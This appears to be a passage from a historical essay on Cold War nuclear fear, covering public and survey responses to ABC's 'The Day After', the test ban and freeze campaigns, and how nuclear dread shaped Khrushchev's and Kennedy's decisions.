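Freeze groups obtained copies of the film before the broadcast and spent months preparing for it. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," said Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War. The groups organized viewing parties with discussion guides, and one organizer suggested displaying the American flag so that nobody would think them unpatriotic. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 250 television and radio programs around the time of the broadcast. A new group called the Day Before planned a hundred community forums to "unleash the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing and despair".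 The plan combined Lifton's theory with something like Macy's workshops, on a far larger scale.

Many conservatives attacked the film before seeing it. The evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal time for supporters of deterrence. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the White House communications director, David Gergen, thought the film would leave people feeling hopeless. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* quotes a Washington Post report that White House officials also expected the film to increase fears about "Reagan's hand on the nuclear trigger".

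Teachers and doctors were more worried about children. Powell (2023) reports in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch alone. One group of education specialists thought children under twelve shouldn't see the film. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, mention further warnings from the American Psychiatric Association and the main associations of pediatricians and child psychiatrists. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff to deal with the film's psychological effects, and doctors in the antinuclear movement cleared their schedules for the following day.

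### The panic that didn't come

As soon as the film ended, ABC went to a live discussion. The host, Ted Koppel, began by assuring viewers that Lawrence, Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still standing. Secretary of State George Shultz then said that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that preventing one had been American policy for decades. The panel that followed included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, the writer Elie Wiesel and three former officials. One of them, Henry Kissinger, called the film simple-minded and complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death".

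The studio audience then asked calm, well-informed questions, and several members had taken notes. Overpeck sees this as evidence that viewers were neither as frightened as conservatives had feared nor as eager to be converted as activists had hoped. But people who go to a television studio to discuss nuclear policy are not typical viewers.

The telephone hotlines are better evidence, and they were mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," said an operator in the Washington area, but the operator thought people had reacted thoughtfully. Some viewers were badly upset. One in Houston nearly fainted, and a ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone called a television station. ABC reported about a thousand calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were in favor of the film.

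The White House received many more calls, but its record of them is weak evidence of public opinion. Under the script on the forms in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)*, callers were told that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war, then asked whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce" nuclear weapons. Someone who hated his arms policy could still say yes. The form had a separate category for fear caused by the film.

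Civil defense planners had made a similar mistake about panic in the 1950s, and British broadcasters may have made it too. In 1965 the BBC judged its own film about a nuclear attack on Britain, Peter Watkins's *The War Game*, too horrifying to broadcast and kept it off television until 1985. The calm response to *The Day After* suggests that the BBC underestimated its viewers, though ABC's viewers had weeks to prepare and saw a milder film. People who stayed calm through *The Day After* might not have stayed calm through *Threads*, which the BBC showed in September 1984. It follows the survivors of an attack on Sheffield for more than a decade, long enough to show children growing up barely able to speak.

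### Anxious for an evening

Daniel and colleagues gave 37 people mood questionnaires just before and just after the film, at a church, in a medical school classroom and in private homes. On an anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80, the average rose from 40.9 to 54.7 among the 32 people with complete scores. Anxiety rose in 28 of them and fell in four. Hostility and depression also rose, and people who had been active on the nuclear issue were no less affected than the others.

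Three days later, the 19 people who returned a final questionnaire averaged 42.2, slightly below their score of 43.8 before the film. This is reassuring, but the other 18 didn't reply, and people who were still upset may have been less willing to think about the film again. The study also had no comparison group, so Daniel and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of other films. Men's anxiety had risen 14 points after a film of woodworking-shop accidents, compared with 11 after *The Day After*. The paper's figures for women contradict each other. A film about a slaughterhouse had depressed people less than *The Day After* did.

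Daniel and colleagues suggested that denial might have protected viewers emotionally from the larger catastrophe, or that a woodworking accident might have felt closer to everyday life. The second explanation is simpler, and it fits the surveys in which people said they feared nuclear war when asked but seldom thought about it.

Researchers also questioned parents of children aged 3 to 18 the night after the broadcast. The parents reported that the film had not upset their children very much overall, but that older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this difference because young children react mainly to what they see and older ones to what it means. A four-year-old may find a monster's face more frightening than the news that a city has been destroyed. In Finland and several other countries, fear of war was greatest at about age twelve. This is compatible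 with the parents' reports, because being upset by a film is different from naming war as one of your greatest fears.

Parents who kept a child from watching were also more likely to have been upset by the film themselves. They may have been protecting a child they knew to be sensitive, or assuming the child would feel as they did. All these results depend on parents knowing what their children felt, and the Swedish and Californian studies suggest that families often did not discuss such feelings.

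### More willing to act, and less hopeful

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports the most informative survey of how people's feelings changed. Schofield and Pavelchak questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. Nuclear war became more salient, and people thought they were less likely to survive it and had less desire to survive it. Their feelings about it became more passive, and they had less confidence that their own actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak called these reactions depressive. Yet people were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

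Research on fear appeals would predict the drop in efficacy, but the rise in intentions is more surprising. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) hypothesized that viewers would become less inclined to act, because the film frightened them without showing them how to remove the threat, but Schofield and Pavelchak found the opposite. One explanation is that people can easily intend to act a few days after a frightening film, even without much hope that acting will help.

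The film offered viewers nothing specific to do. Three weeks earlier, Sagan had described nuclear winter to the millions of readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Beside his article, *Parade* printed a box telling readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and promised to deliver the letters. Powell thinks this was a strikingly small remedy for the end of the world, but readers could at least do it that afternoon. An antinuclear group tried to buy time during *The Day After* to advertise a telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR, but ABC refused to run the advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterward. If Daniel and colleagues' 19 viewers were typical, much of the anxiety would have faded by then.

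Few of the good intentions seem to have led to action. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilized a new antinuclear crusade. Peace Magazine, writing from inside the movement, similarly thought that films such as *The Day After* and *Threads* had made people more aware of nuclear war and more supportive of disarmament, but had not made large numbers of them active.

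### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

Comparing people who saw *The Day After* with people who didn't doesn't measure the film's effect well, because nearly everyone had heard about it. Suppose Helen doesn't watch it, but her son's school has sent home a leaflet about it, the news has shown clips, and on Monday everyone at the lumber yard is discussing it. A researcher who treats her as unexposed will underestimate the film's effect.

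People also chose whether to watch. In the University of Connecticut research, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see the film, and seeing it had no detectable effect. A researcher who questioned them only after the broadcast would have found that viewers felt more control than non-viewers, and would have credited the film. Other people stayed away because they were already concerned about nuclear war. A critic in Television Quarterly (1984) nearly didn't watch because the film seemed to be for people who had never given nuclear war much thought. More than half of American adults watched, so non-viewers were the minority.

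Questioning both groups before and after the film removes the differences that were already there. The calculation is

effect of watching = change among viewers − change among non-viewers

Suppose viewers' concern about nuclear war rises from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale, while non-viewers' concern rises from 3 to 4.5. Comparing the groups only after the film would suggest that watching it raised concern by 2.5 points, but 2 of those points were there beforehand. Comparing how much each group changed gives an effect of 0.5 points. But if the controversy over the film caused the 1.5-point rise among non-viewers and an equal rise among viewers, then ABC's decision to make the film raised viewers' concern by the full 2 points, four times the estimated effect of watching it.

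Many of the effects that Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared in their whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. The two researchers concluded that the publicity was partly responsible.

Other news could also cause a change across the whole sample. Nelson and Slem (1984), for example, gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Between those dates, the West German parliament approved the new American missiles and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Either event could have made people gloomier about nuclear war on its own. To separate the film's effect from that of the news, researchers would have needed a group that followed the news but had heard nothing about the film. Such a group would have been hard to find in the United States by late November.

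### Did the film change public opinion?

Many people now believe that *The Day After* was influential. Dawkins (2021) argues in *The Pragmatic Interplay Between Media and Political Policy* that public anxiety after the film led to rapid changes in Reagan's policy. Webb (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, calls the film the most influential American cultural event to inform people of the horrors of nuclear war. The television producer David Craig subtitled his book about the film *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. But he conceded in an interview with GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the film caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion, because most people already favored disarmament.

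The polls support his concession. Crossen and colleagues, including William Adams of George Washington University, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports that the questions covered defense spending, the freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of a war, and people's sense of political efficacy. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. A George Washington University poll, apparently the same one, found that support for the freeze had not changed.

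The one surprise was that Reagan gained support. Crossen and colleagues compared this to the way people rally around a president in a crisis. Some people interviewed after the film may also have just heard Shultz say that the administration wanted to prevent what they had seen. *Time* reported another poll in which, after the film, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought a war was likely.

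These findings contradict Schofield and Pavelchak's less than they seem to. A survey on the evening of the broadcast would miss any change that weeks of publicity had already caused, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier. They also pointed out that most polls asked about government policy, while they were most interested in feelings and beliefs. Someone can become more afraid of nuclear war and still think that Reagan's policy, or the freeze, is the best way to prevent it.

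Two families interviewed by a television news program show how this can happen. The Levys supported deterrence and the Bartons supported the freeze, but both thought the film argued against deterrence. The Levys dismissed it as propaganda, while the Bartons welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families came away more certain of what they already believed.

The film also came too late to start the scare of the early 1980s. In Powell's survey data, Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast. By then as many as eight in ten supported a freeze, which left little room for support to grow. A yes-or-no question about the freeze would also have missed any supporters who came to care more about it.

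ABC's 1987 series *Amerika*, about life under Soviet occupation, also did little to change viewers' opinions, although liberals had expected it to stir up hostility. EPPC (1987), a column by George Weigel of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, reports that Adams questioned viewers before and after this series too. The share who thought the United States spent too much on its military fell from 45% to 42%, and opinion of the United Nations hardly moved, even though the occupying troops in the series traveled under its flag. Weigel had called *The Day After* "nuclear pornography" and warned that a politics of fear would tear the country apart. He acknowledged that the numbers did not yet support this warning.

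### Changes the surveys would miss

A national poll can miss a change that affects millions of people. If two polls of 500 people each, one before the film and one after, found about 80% in favor of a freeze, sampling error could hide a real rise of up to about five percentage points, or more than eight million adults in 1983. Even a thousandth of that number would have added substantially to the movement's most active members.

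Most of the studies also ended within days or weeks. Six months later, journalists gathered high-school students from New York and Chicago. One said the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in their vote that fall. Another said his friends had called it a "flop" and soon stopped talking about it. In January 1985 a poll of 1,017 adults found growing attention to nuclear war, but the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* reports that worry about unemployment was fading at the same time. Nuclear war could therefore have risen among the public's concerns even if the film had been forgotten.

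Surveys of the public also can't show how the film affected the few people who controlled the weapons. Reagan watched it and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

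## Public fear and policy in the test ban and freeze campaigns

Two American campaigns were better at turning fear into a demand than *The Day After*, which frightened millions of people without giving them anything to do. In the late 1950s, people afraid of radioactive fallout called for an end to nuclear tests, and in the early 1980s, people afraid of nuclear war called for a freeze on the arsenals. The test ban campaign got a treaty in 1963. The freeze campaign was much larger but never got the agreement it wanted, and scholars still disagree about how much it changed American policy.

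### Strontium in the milk

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to *From Activism to Apathy*, that year's tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk. The body handles strontium much like calcium and stores it in growing bones and teeth, so children were the most exposed. A citizens' committee in St. Louis collected baby teeth so that scientists could measure the strontium in them. Linus Pauling, Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

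Hollywood made films about monsters created by radiation, such as the twelve-foot ants that emerge from a New Mexico test site in *Them!* The Eisenhower administration worried more about *On the Beach* (1959), in which the last Australians choose suicide before the radiation can kill them. Leo Hoegh, the civil defense director, complained to the Cabinet that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness", which made it harder to persuade people to prepare. Other officials warned that it might lead audiences to think of "radical solutions" instead of disarmament with safeguards.

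The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in November 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement. A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, his brow furrowed, looking at a young girl over the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York in May 1960, where the speakers ranged from a former Republican presidential candidate to a socialist. Women Strike for Peace, which began around Washington in 1961, soon organized demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. Public opinion was already on their side in late 1959, when 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to nuclear testing.

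### A danger people could measure

A nuclear war would have killed far more people than nuclear tests did, but the tests were easier to organize against. Suppose a mother is pouring milk for her young son in 1959. She doesn't have to imagine a Soviet attack or decide how likely one is, because fallout from the tests is already in the milk, and a laboratory can confirm it. The harm would come to her own child, and some of it would come from a government she helps to elect. She also knows that ending the tests would stop new fallout. Within a few years the levels in milk would drop, so she could see that the ban had worked.

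Helen has none of these advantages when she worries about war in 1983. Nobody can measure the chance of war, and if a treaty cut it from 1% a year to 0.5%, her life would look the same.

A ban on tests in the atmosphere also required less trust in the Soviet government, because fallout drifts across borders and reveals them. Underground tests are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes, and the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how often to inspect each other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests legal. It nearly solved the problem of strontium in milk but did very little to limit nuclear weapons.

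### Why concern collapsed after 1963

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963. I. F. Stone, a left-wing journalist who was usually less optimistic, wrote, "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again." The following spring, only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention, which had once attracted hundreds, and the organization disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

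The arms race continued after the test ban treaty. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, partly because both superpowers had suspended testing for almost three years of the earlier period. Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, a critical history of the disarmament movement, notes that the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s and was smaller by the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was catching up, and American engineers were developing missiles that could each carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads. The physicist Bernard Feld said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

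Boyer doubted that psychic numbing could fully explain the public's silence. If everyone had been numb since Hiroshima, numbness could not explain why far more people marched in 1961 than in 1965. He raised the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, who had been influential throughout.

He suggested several other reasons. Treaties and summit meetings made the risk seem smaller, and the danger felt less immediate once the tests moved underground and civil defense became less visible. Officials promoted nuclear power as the key to a golden age, which improved the atom's image. Nuclear strategy became the specialty of a small group of experts, whose theory of deterrence implied that the arms race would eventually settle into a stable balance. The Vietnam War and the new student left then took up the activists' time and anger.

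The treaty and the easing of tension are better explanations for the fall in concern than the developments that came later. The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam. Nuclear power gained momentum in the mid-1960s, and deterrence theory got most of its publicity later still. These developments help explain why concern stayed low.

A lower expectation of war was probably not the whole reason either, because in 1959 people named war as the most urgent problem even though few thought it was coming soon. News about fallout may have kept the subject in people's minds, in which case the treaty removed that reminder by reducing fallout.

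The Vietnam War did much to draw attention away from nuclear weapons. In a 1969 Gallup poll on the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63% of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. At SANE's July 1966 board meeting, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. Student radicals who went to organize the poor found that poor people were much less concerned about the arms race than about garbage collection.

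Several of these conditions reversed in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the movement's revival to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of the Cold War. Nuclear power, which had helped calm people in the 1960s, now frightened them. This gives Boyer's account some support, although his reasons and these changes overlap too much to tell which mattered most.

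### Fear as a reason to rearm

People who were afraid of nuclear war could also conclude that their country needed more nuclear weapons. The Gaither committee, which recommended $25 billion worth of fallout shelters in 1957, mainly wanted to strengthen American bomber and missile forces. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The Gaither Report was secret, but its main conclusions soon reached the newspapers.

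The fear that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles became known as the "missile gap", and Kennedy used it against the Republicans in the 1960 election. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's administration had already begun to expand the American missile force, and the expansion continued.

In 1976 a group of former officials and other advocates of a stronger defense founded the Committee on the Present Danger. One of them was Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither Report. They argued that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that Americans were dangerously complacent about it. Reagan was a member, and as president he appointed many other members to his administration. Like Lifton, the committee's members thought Americans were failing to feel a fear they ought to feel, but they wanted Americans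 to fear the Russians rather than the weapons.

Fear of the Russians often worked against disarmament. *From Activism to Apathy* reports that public opposition to testing weakened when relations with Moscow were tense and surged when they improved. Ford quotes Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, who said that the appeal of disarmament declines "in proportion to perceived threats to national security". President Carter took office hoping to eliminate nuclear weapons, but after watching the Soviet arsenal grow, he approved the new MX missile and agreed to station missiles in Europe.

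In the late 1940s, fear produced little protest. Waging Nonviolence's *mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017) explains that people were still afraid of the bomb but had little hope of getting rid of it as the Cold War worsened, and that they also feared being labeled subversives. The campaign against fallout faced the same suspicion of subversion. In 1960 a senator accused SANE of harboring communists. SANE responded by barring communists from membership, and Pauling and several others left.

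### A freeze on both sides

Randall Forsberg found a demand that people could support whether they feared the weapons or the Russians. She had started as a typist at a peace research institute. There she learned that the superpowers had failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would accept only three. In an account published by Macmillan, she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?"

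In December 1979 Forsberg spoke to a meeting of peace groups that wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She told them most Americans would agree if the groups also asked the Soviet Union to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980 and quoted in *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*, proposed a mutual freeze on "all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of new missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them. Someone who distrusted the Soviet Union could sign it without asking the United States to disarm first.

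Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the campaign spread. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. The organizers then put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, and worked through churches, unions and town meetings. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and the campaign delivered 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities.

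These are enormous numbers for a campaign, but 2.3 million signatures is only about one for every hundred Americans. This fits Fiske's finding that few people took any action against nuclear war. The freeze did much better when it asked people to tick a box on a ballot they were already filling in, because they didn't have to join a peace group or keep thinking about nuclear war afterward.

Under a freeze, ordinary people would have had no measurement to watch improve, as they did with a test ban. A freeze was also harder to check, because inspectors would have had to look for weapons production inside factories. But it was simple enough for a town meeting to debate, and the Reagan administration gave people reasons to want it. Its officials had talked rather freely about fighting a nuclear war, so peace groups could portray Reagan as the "Mad Bomber", as Waging Nonviolence puts it. Americans'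 fear of their own government may explain why they joined the freeze campaign at a time of high tension, when support for a test ban would have weakened.

Reagan answered the freeze campaign by appealing to an older fear, that of the Soviet Union. In July 1982 he said that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", and that November he claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated it.

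The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. The new American missiles arrived in Western Europe that autumn despite huge protests. In 1984 the Democrats included the freeze in their platform and lost the presidential election. Press coverage declined after 1983, and the movement dwindled. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE.

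Most Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze, but they wouldn't necessarily choose a president because of it. Reagan had also made the choice less stark. From April 1982 he repeatedly said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them. In March 1983 he proposed a defense against missiles, which offered frightened voters hope of protection that, unlike a freeze, didn't depend on Soviet cooperation.

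### Did the protests change policy?

Wittner gives the protesters most of the credit for nuclear restraint. In *The Power of Protest* he says that writing the history of that restraint without them would be like writing the history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. In a discussion at the Wilson Center he credited public pressure with the 1958 halt to testing and with Kennedy's signing of the 1963 treaty. He thinks the freeze campaign forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy.

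There is good evidence that the freeze campaign worried the White House. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that it had threatened both congressional support for new weapons and Reagan's re-election. In the spring of 1982, officials from several departments formed a group to counter the movement's influence on public opinion. This doesn't show that the movement changed arms policy, since a government can take a movement seriously and respond only with better publicity.

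Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had taken part in the freeze campaign as a student, makes a narrower claim. His *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) analyzed American decisions during the Cold War statistically and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons. There were few such decisions, so his case studies matter at least as much as the statistics. He summarizes the case studies in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), concluding that protest helped put arms control on the government's agenda but had little effect on the terms once serious negotiations began. Eisenhower was interested in arms control but preferred other proposals, and protest at home and abroad persuaded his administration that testing had to come first. The freeze campaign made Reagan's administration start talks with the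 Soviets earlier than it had planned, though the administration never adopted the freeze.

Ford, whose book comes from a think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, thinks Wittner and Knopf have the history nearly backward. He argues that American leaders got good agreements by resisting the protesters and putting military interests first. Much of his evidence comes from Wittner's and Knopf's own books, and it fits Knopf's later summary better than Ford suggests.

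| Talks | Protest when they began | American military interest |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Growing, largely about fallout | Keeping the option to test underground |
| Strategic arms limitation (SALT) | Little | Slowing a Soviet buildup that Nixon feared would overtake the United States |
| Missiles in Europe | Large in Western Europe | Countering the Soviet SS-20 missiles |
| Strategic arms reduction (START) | Near the peak of the freeze | Making room for 100 new MX missiles while cutting the largest Soviet ones |

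Three of the four sets of talks began at a time of considerable protest. The exception, SALT, shows that governments could also negotiate without it, which complicates Wittner's claim that the movement's weakness in the early 1970s was to blame for the arms buildup that followed. The terms reflected American military interests in all four cases. Reagan made his first START proposal in June 1982, the same month as the New York march. It would have limited each side to 110 of the largest missiles, when the Soviet Union had about 300. The timing fits Knopf's argument, but freeze activists would not have proposed those terms.

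The test ban fits the same pattern. Public anger about fallout helps explain why the superpowers negotiated about tests at all, but they stopped only the tests that put fallout in milk, partly because of military interests.

Ford's strongest example is the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet SS-20s in place when the United States had deployed nothing comparable. Moscow had good reason to favor a freeze, and proposed its own freeze resolutions at the United Nations. Reagan deployed the American missiles in 1983, and four years later both sides agreed to scrap theirs. If he had accepted the freeze the protesters wanted, he would have had less to offer in exchange for the Soviet missiles.

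But the deployments alone didn't produce the treaty. The Soviet Union first responded by walking out of the talks, and it agreed to the treaty only after Gorbachev came to power. With another leader in Moscow, the result might have been more missiles on both sides. Protest also helped start the talks. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner traces the first signs of its influence to early 1981, when West European leaders were pressing the Reagan administration to resume them.

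Ford also argues that protest could weaken democracies but have little effect on a dictatorship. The Soviet government financed friendly peace groups in the West and suppressed independent ones at home. Ford accepts that Moscow didn't run the Western movement, but thinks Moscow benefited from it. His argument is a serious objection to any campaign that asks only one side to disarm, and the freeze campaign partly answered it by demanding a mutual halt.

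Gorbachev may be an exception to Ford's rule. He met leaders of the Western peace movement and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of "various antiwar organizations". A politician trying to win over Western opinion had obvious reasons to say so. But Wittner points out that Gorbachev also stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, as activists had urged. If the activists did persuade him, American protesters may have had more influence in Moscow than in Washington. Ford thinks it more likely that Gorbachev recognized that the Soviet Union could not win the arms race and that his reforms were easing tension. These explanations are compatible, since a leader looking for a way out of the arms race would have been more willing to listen to people who proposed one.

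In a discussion at the Wilson Center, the diplomat James Goodby objected to a different part of Wittner's account. He agreed that public pressure had affected policy, but thought Wittner had neglected career diplomats and had treated presidents as if they came to office with no opinions of their own. Goodby considered Reagan the most antinuclear president since 1945. Knopf sees some evidence that the freeze helped bring out Reagan's existing antinuclear leanings, so the campaign may have moved him partly because he was afraid of nuclear war himself.

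## Leaders' own dread and arms control

Nikita Khrushchev, John Kennedy, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev all left evidence that nuclear war frightened them, and all four agreed to limit nuclear weapons. They could act on their fear directly, unlike a frightened voter. But each also had military, economic or political reasons to make a deal, so the fear may have added little. Its effect is easiest to see where a leader gave up something he badly wanted to avoid a war.

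### Khrushchev's sleepless nights

Khrushchev recalled that when he became head of the Soviet Communist Party and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he "couldn't sleep for several days". He said he slept again once he had decided that "we could never possibly use these weapons". PBS's *Nikita Khrushchev (1894-1971)* dates this to a briefing in September 1953. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, connect it with a report he received in April 1954 from Igor Kurchatov, the physicist behind the Soviet bomb. Kurchatov wrote that massive use of the weapons would annihilate the countries at war. When Khrushchev asked him to explain, Kurchatov said the report understated the danger. Khrushchev told the story of his sleepless nights years later, and nobody can check it. There is less evidence for a more famous line attributed to him, that survivors of a nuclear war would envy the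 dead. According to Today in Science History, nobody has found it in his speeches or writings.

At first Khrushchev's fear did not show in his politics. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilization. Khrushchev, who was competing with him for power, used the remark against him. When the party leadership removed Malenkov in January 1955, the foreign minister got a roar of laughter by suggesting that anyone who expected a war to end civilization had something other than a head on his shoulders. Khrushchev adopted much the same view as Malenkov a year later, after a hydrogen bomb test had excited and horrified his colleagues.

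Once Khrushchev believed that no sane leader would start a nuclear war, threatening one seemed safe to him. He asked a group of Iranian visitors whether they would find it interesting "to catch several hydrogen bombs". In a speech that Time's *Foreign Relations* reported, he said he would be glad if Soviet bombs never exploded over cities, but that they should "affect the nerves" of anyone who wanted war.

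In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave Berlin within six months. He put the chance of a general war over the city at about 5%. At those odds, three such crises would carry a 14% chance of war, and Craig and Radchenko think the risk bothered him. In January 1959 he sent a confidant to Washington to explain that the demand was not an ultimatum. He revived the demand in 1961 and then settled for a wall around West Berlin, which left the Western troops where they were.

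Between these crises Khrushchev tried to reduce the danger. In December 1959 he persuaded his colleagues to cut the army by at least a million men, and in February 1960 he suggested offering to destroy all ballistic missiles. The army cuts would also have freed money for the economy, which was reason enough to make them. He thought President Eisenhower understood the danger as he did, and the two planned to meet in Paris in May.

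On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Khrushchev's family recalled that he had long known about the flights and that being unable to stop them had hurt his pride. Eisenhower refused to apologize, and Khrushchev broke up the summit. He was presumably still afraid of nuclear war, but with no war imminent, the insult mattered more to him.

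### Kennedy's first briefing

On 20 July 1961, during the second Berlin crisis, a secret panel of mostly military and intelligence officials briefed Kennedy on what a nuclear war would do (National Security Archive, 2014). The panel assumed a surprise attack in late 1963 after a period of tension, according to a memorandum for Vice President Johnson published by The American Prospect (1994). It estimated that 48 to 71 million Americans would be killed outright, and that after a month 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China (Free Government Information).

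Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the briefing "an awesome experience". Kennedy turned to him, possibly afterward, and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms* reports that Kennedy ordered everyone present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting.

Five days later Kennedy gave the television address that set off the shelter scare. In September the military chiefs briefed him on the actual war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961) describes it as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces in an initial attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The July briefing may have horrified Kennedy, but it did not make him give way over Berlin. When he came close to war the following year, he knew from that briefing how destructive it was likely to be.

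### Ten letters in October 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the Cuban missile crisis, and they were not good at reading each other. In a letter on 24 October, Khrushchev condemned the American naval blockade of Cuba and warned of the "abyss" of a nuclear war. Kennedy concluded that the Soviet ships would force their way through. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter, and they did so while still more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade.

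Two days later, Khrushchev's tone had changed. In a letter of 26 October 1962, he wrote that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ends only after it "has rolled through cities and villages". He told Kennedy that they were pulling on the ends of a rope with a knot of war in it, and that if they kept pulling, even the man who tied the knot would be unable to undo it. He then proposed that the United States promise not to invade Cuba, in which case Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay there.

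Khrushchev sounds frightened in this letter, but he was also bargaining, and he still insisted that the missiles were purely defensive. His private remarks and orders are better evidence of how he felt. He twice told the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. On 25 October he told his colleagues that "the future depends not on Cuba but on our country". When Fidel Castro urged him to strike the Americans first, he asked whether this was "temporary madness or the absence of brains".

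A leader could have made the same retreat without feeling much. The United States had far more missiles and controlled the sea around Cuba, so Khrushchev was in a weak position. In return for withdrawing, he also got the promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

But Craig and Radchenko find that Khrushchev was already willing to settle without a deal on the US missiles in Turkey. On 28 October he had his acceptance read over the radio, uncoded, because he feared that a delay could lead to war. Castro learned of it from the broadcast. A calm strategist might also have hurried if he thought an accident was becoming more likely by the hour, so fear and calculation are hard to separate. In either case, Khrushchev put ending the crisis ahead of the prestige that had mattered so much to him in 1960.

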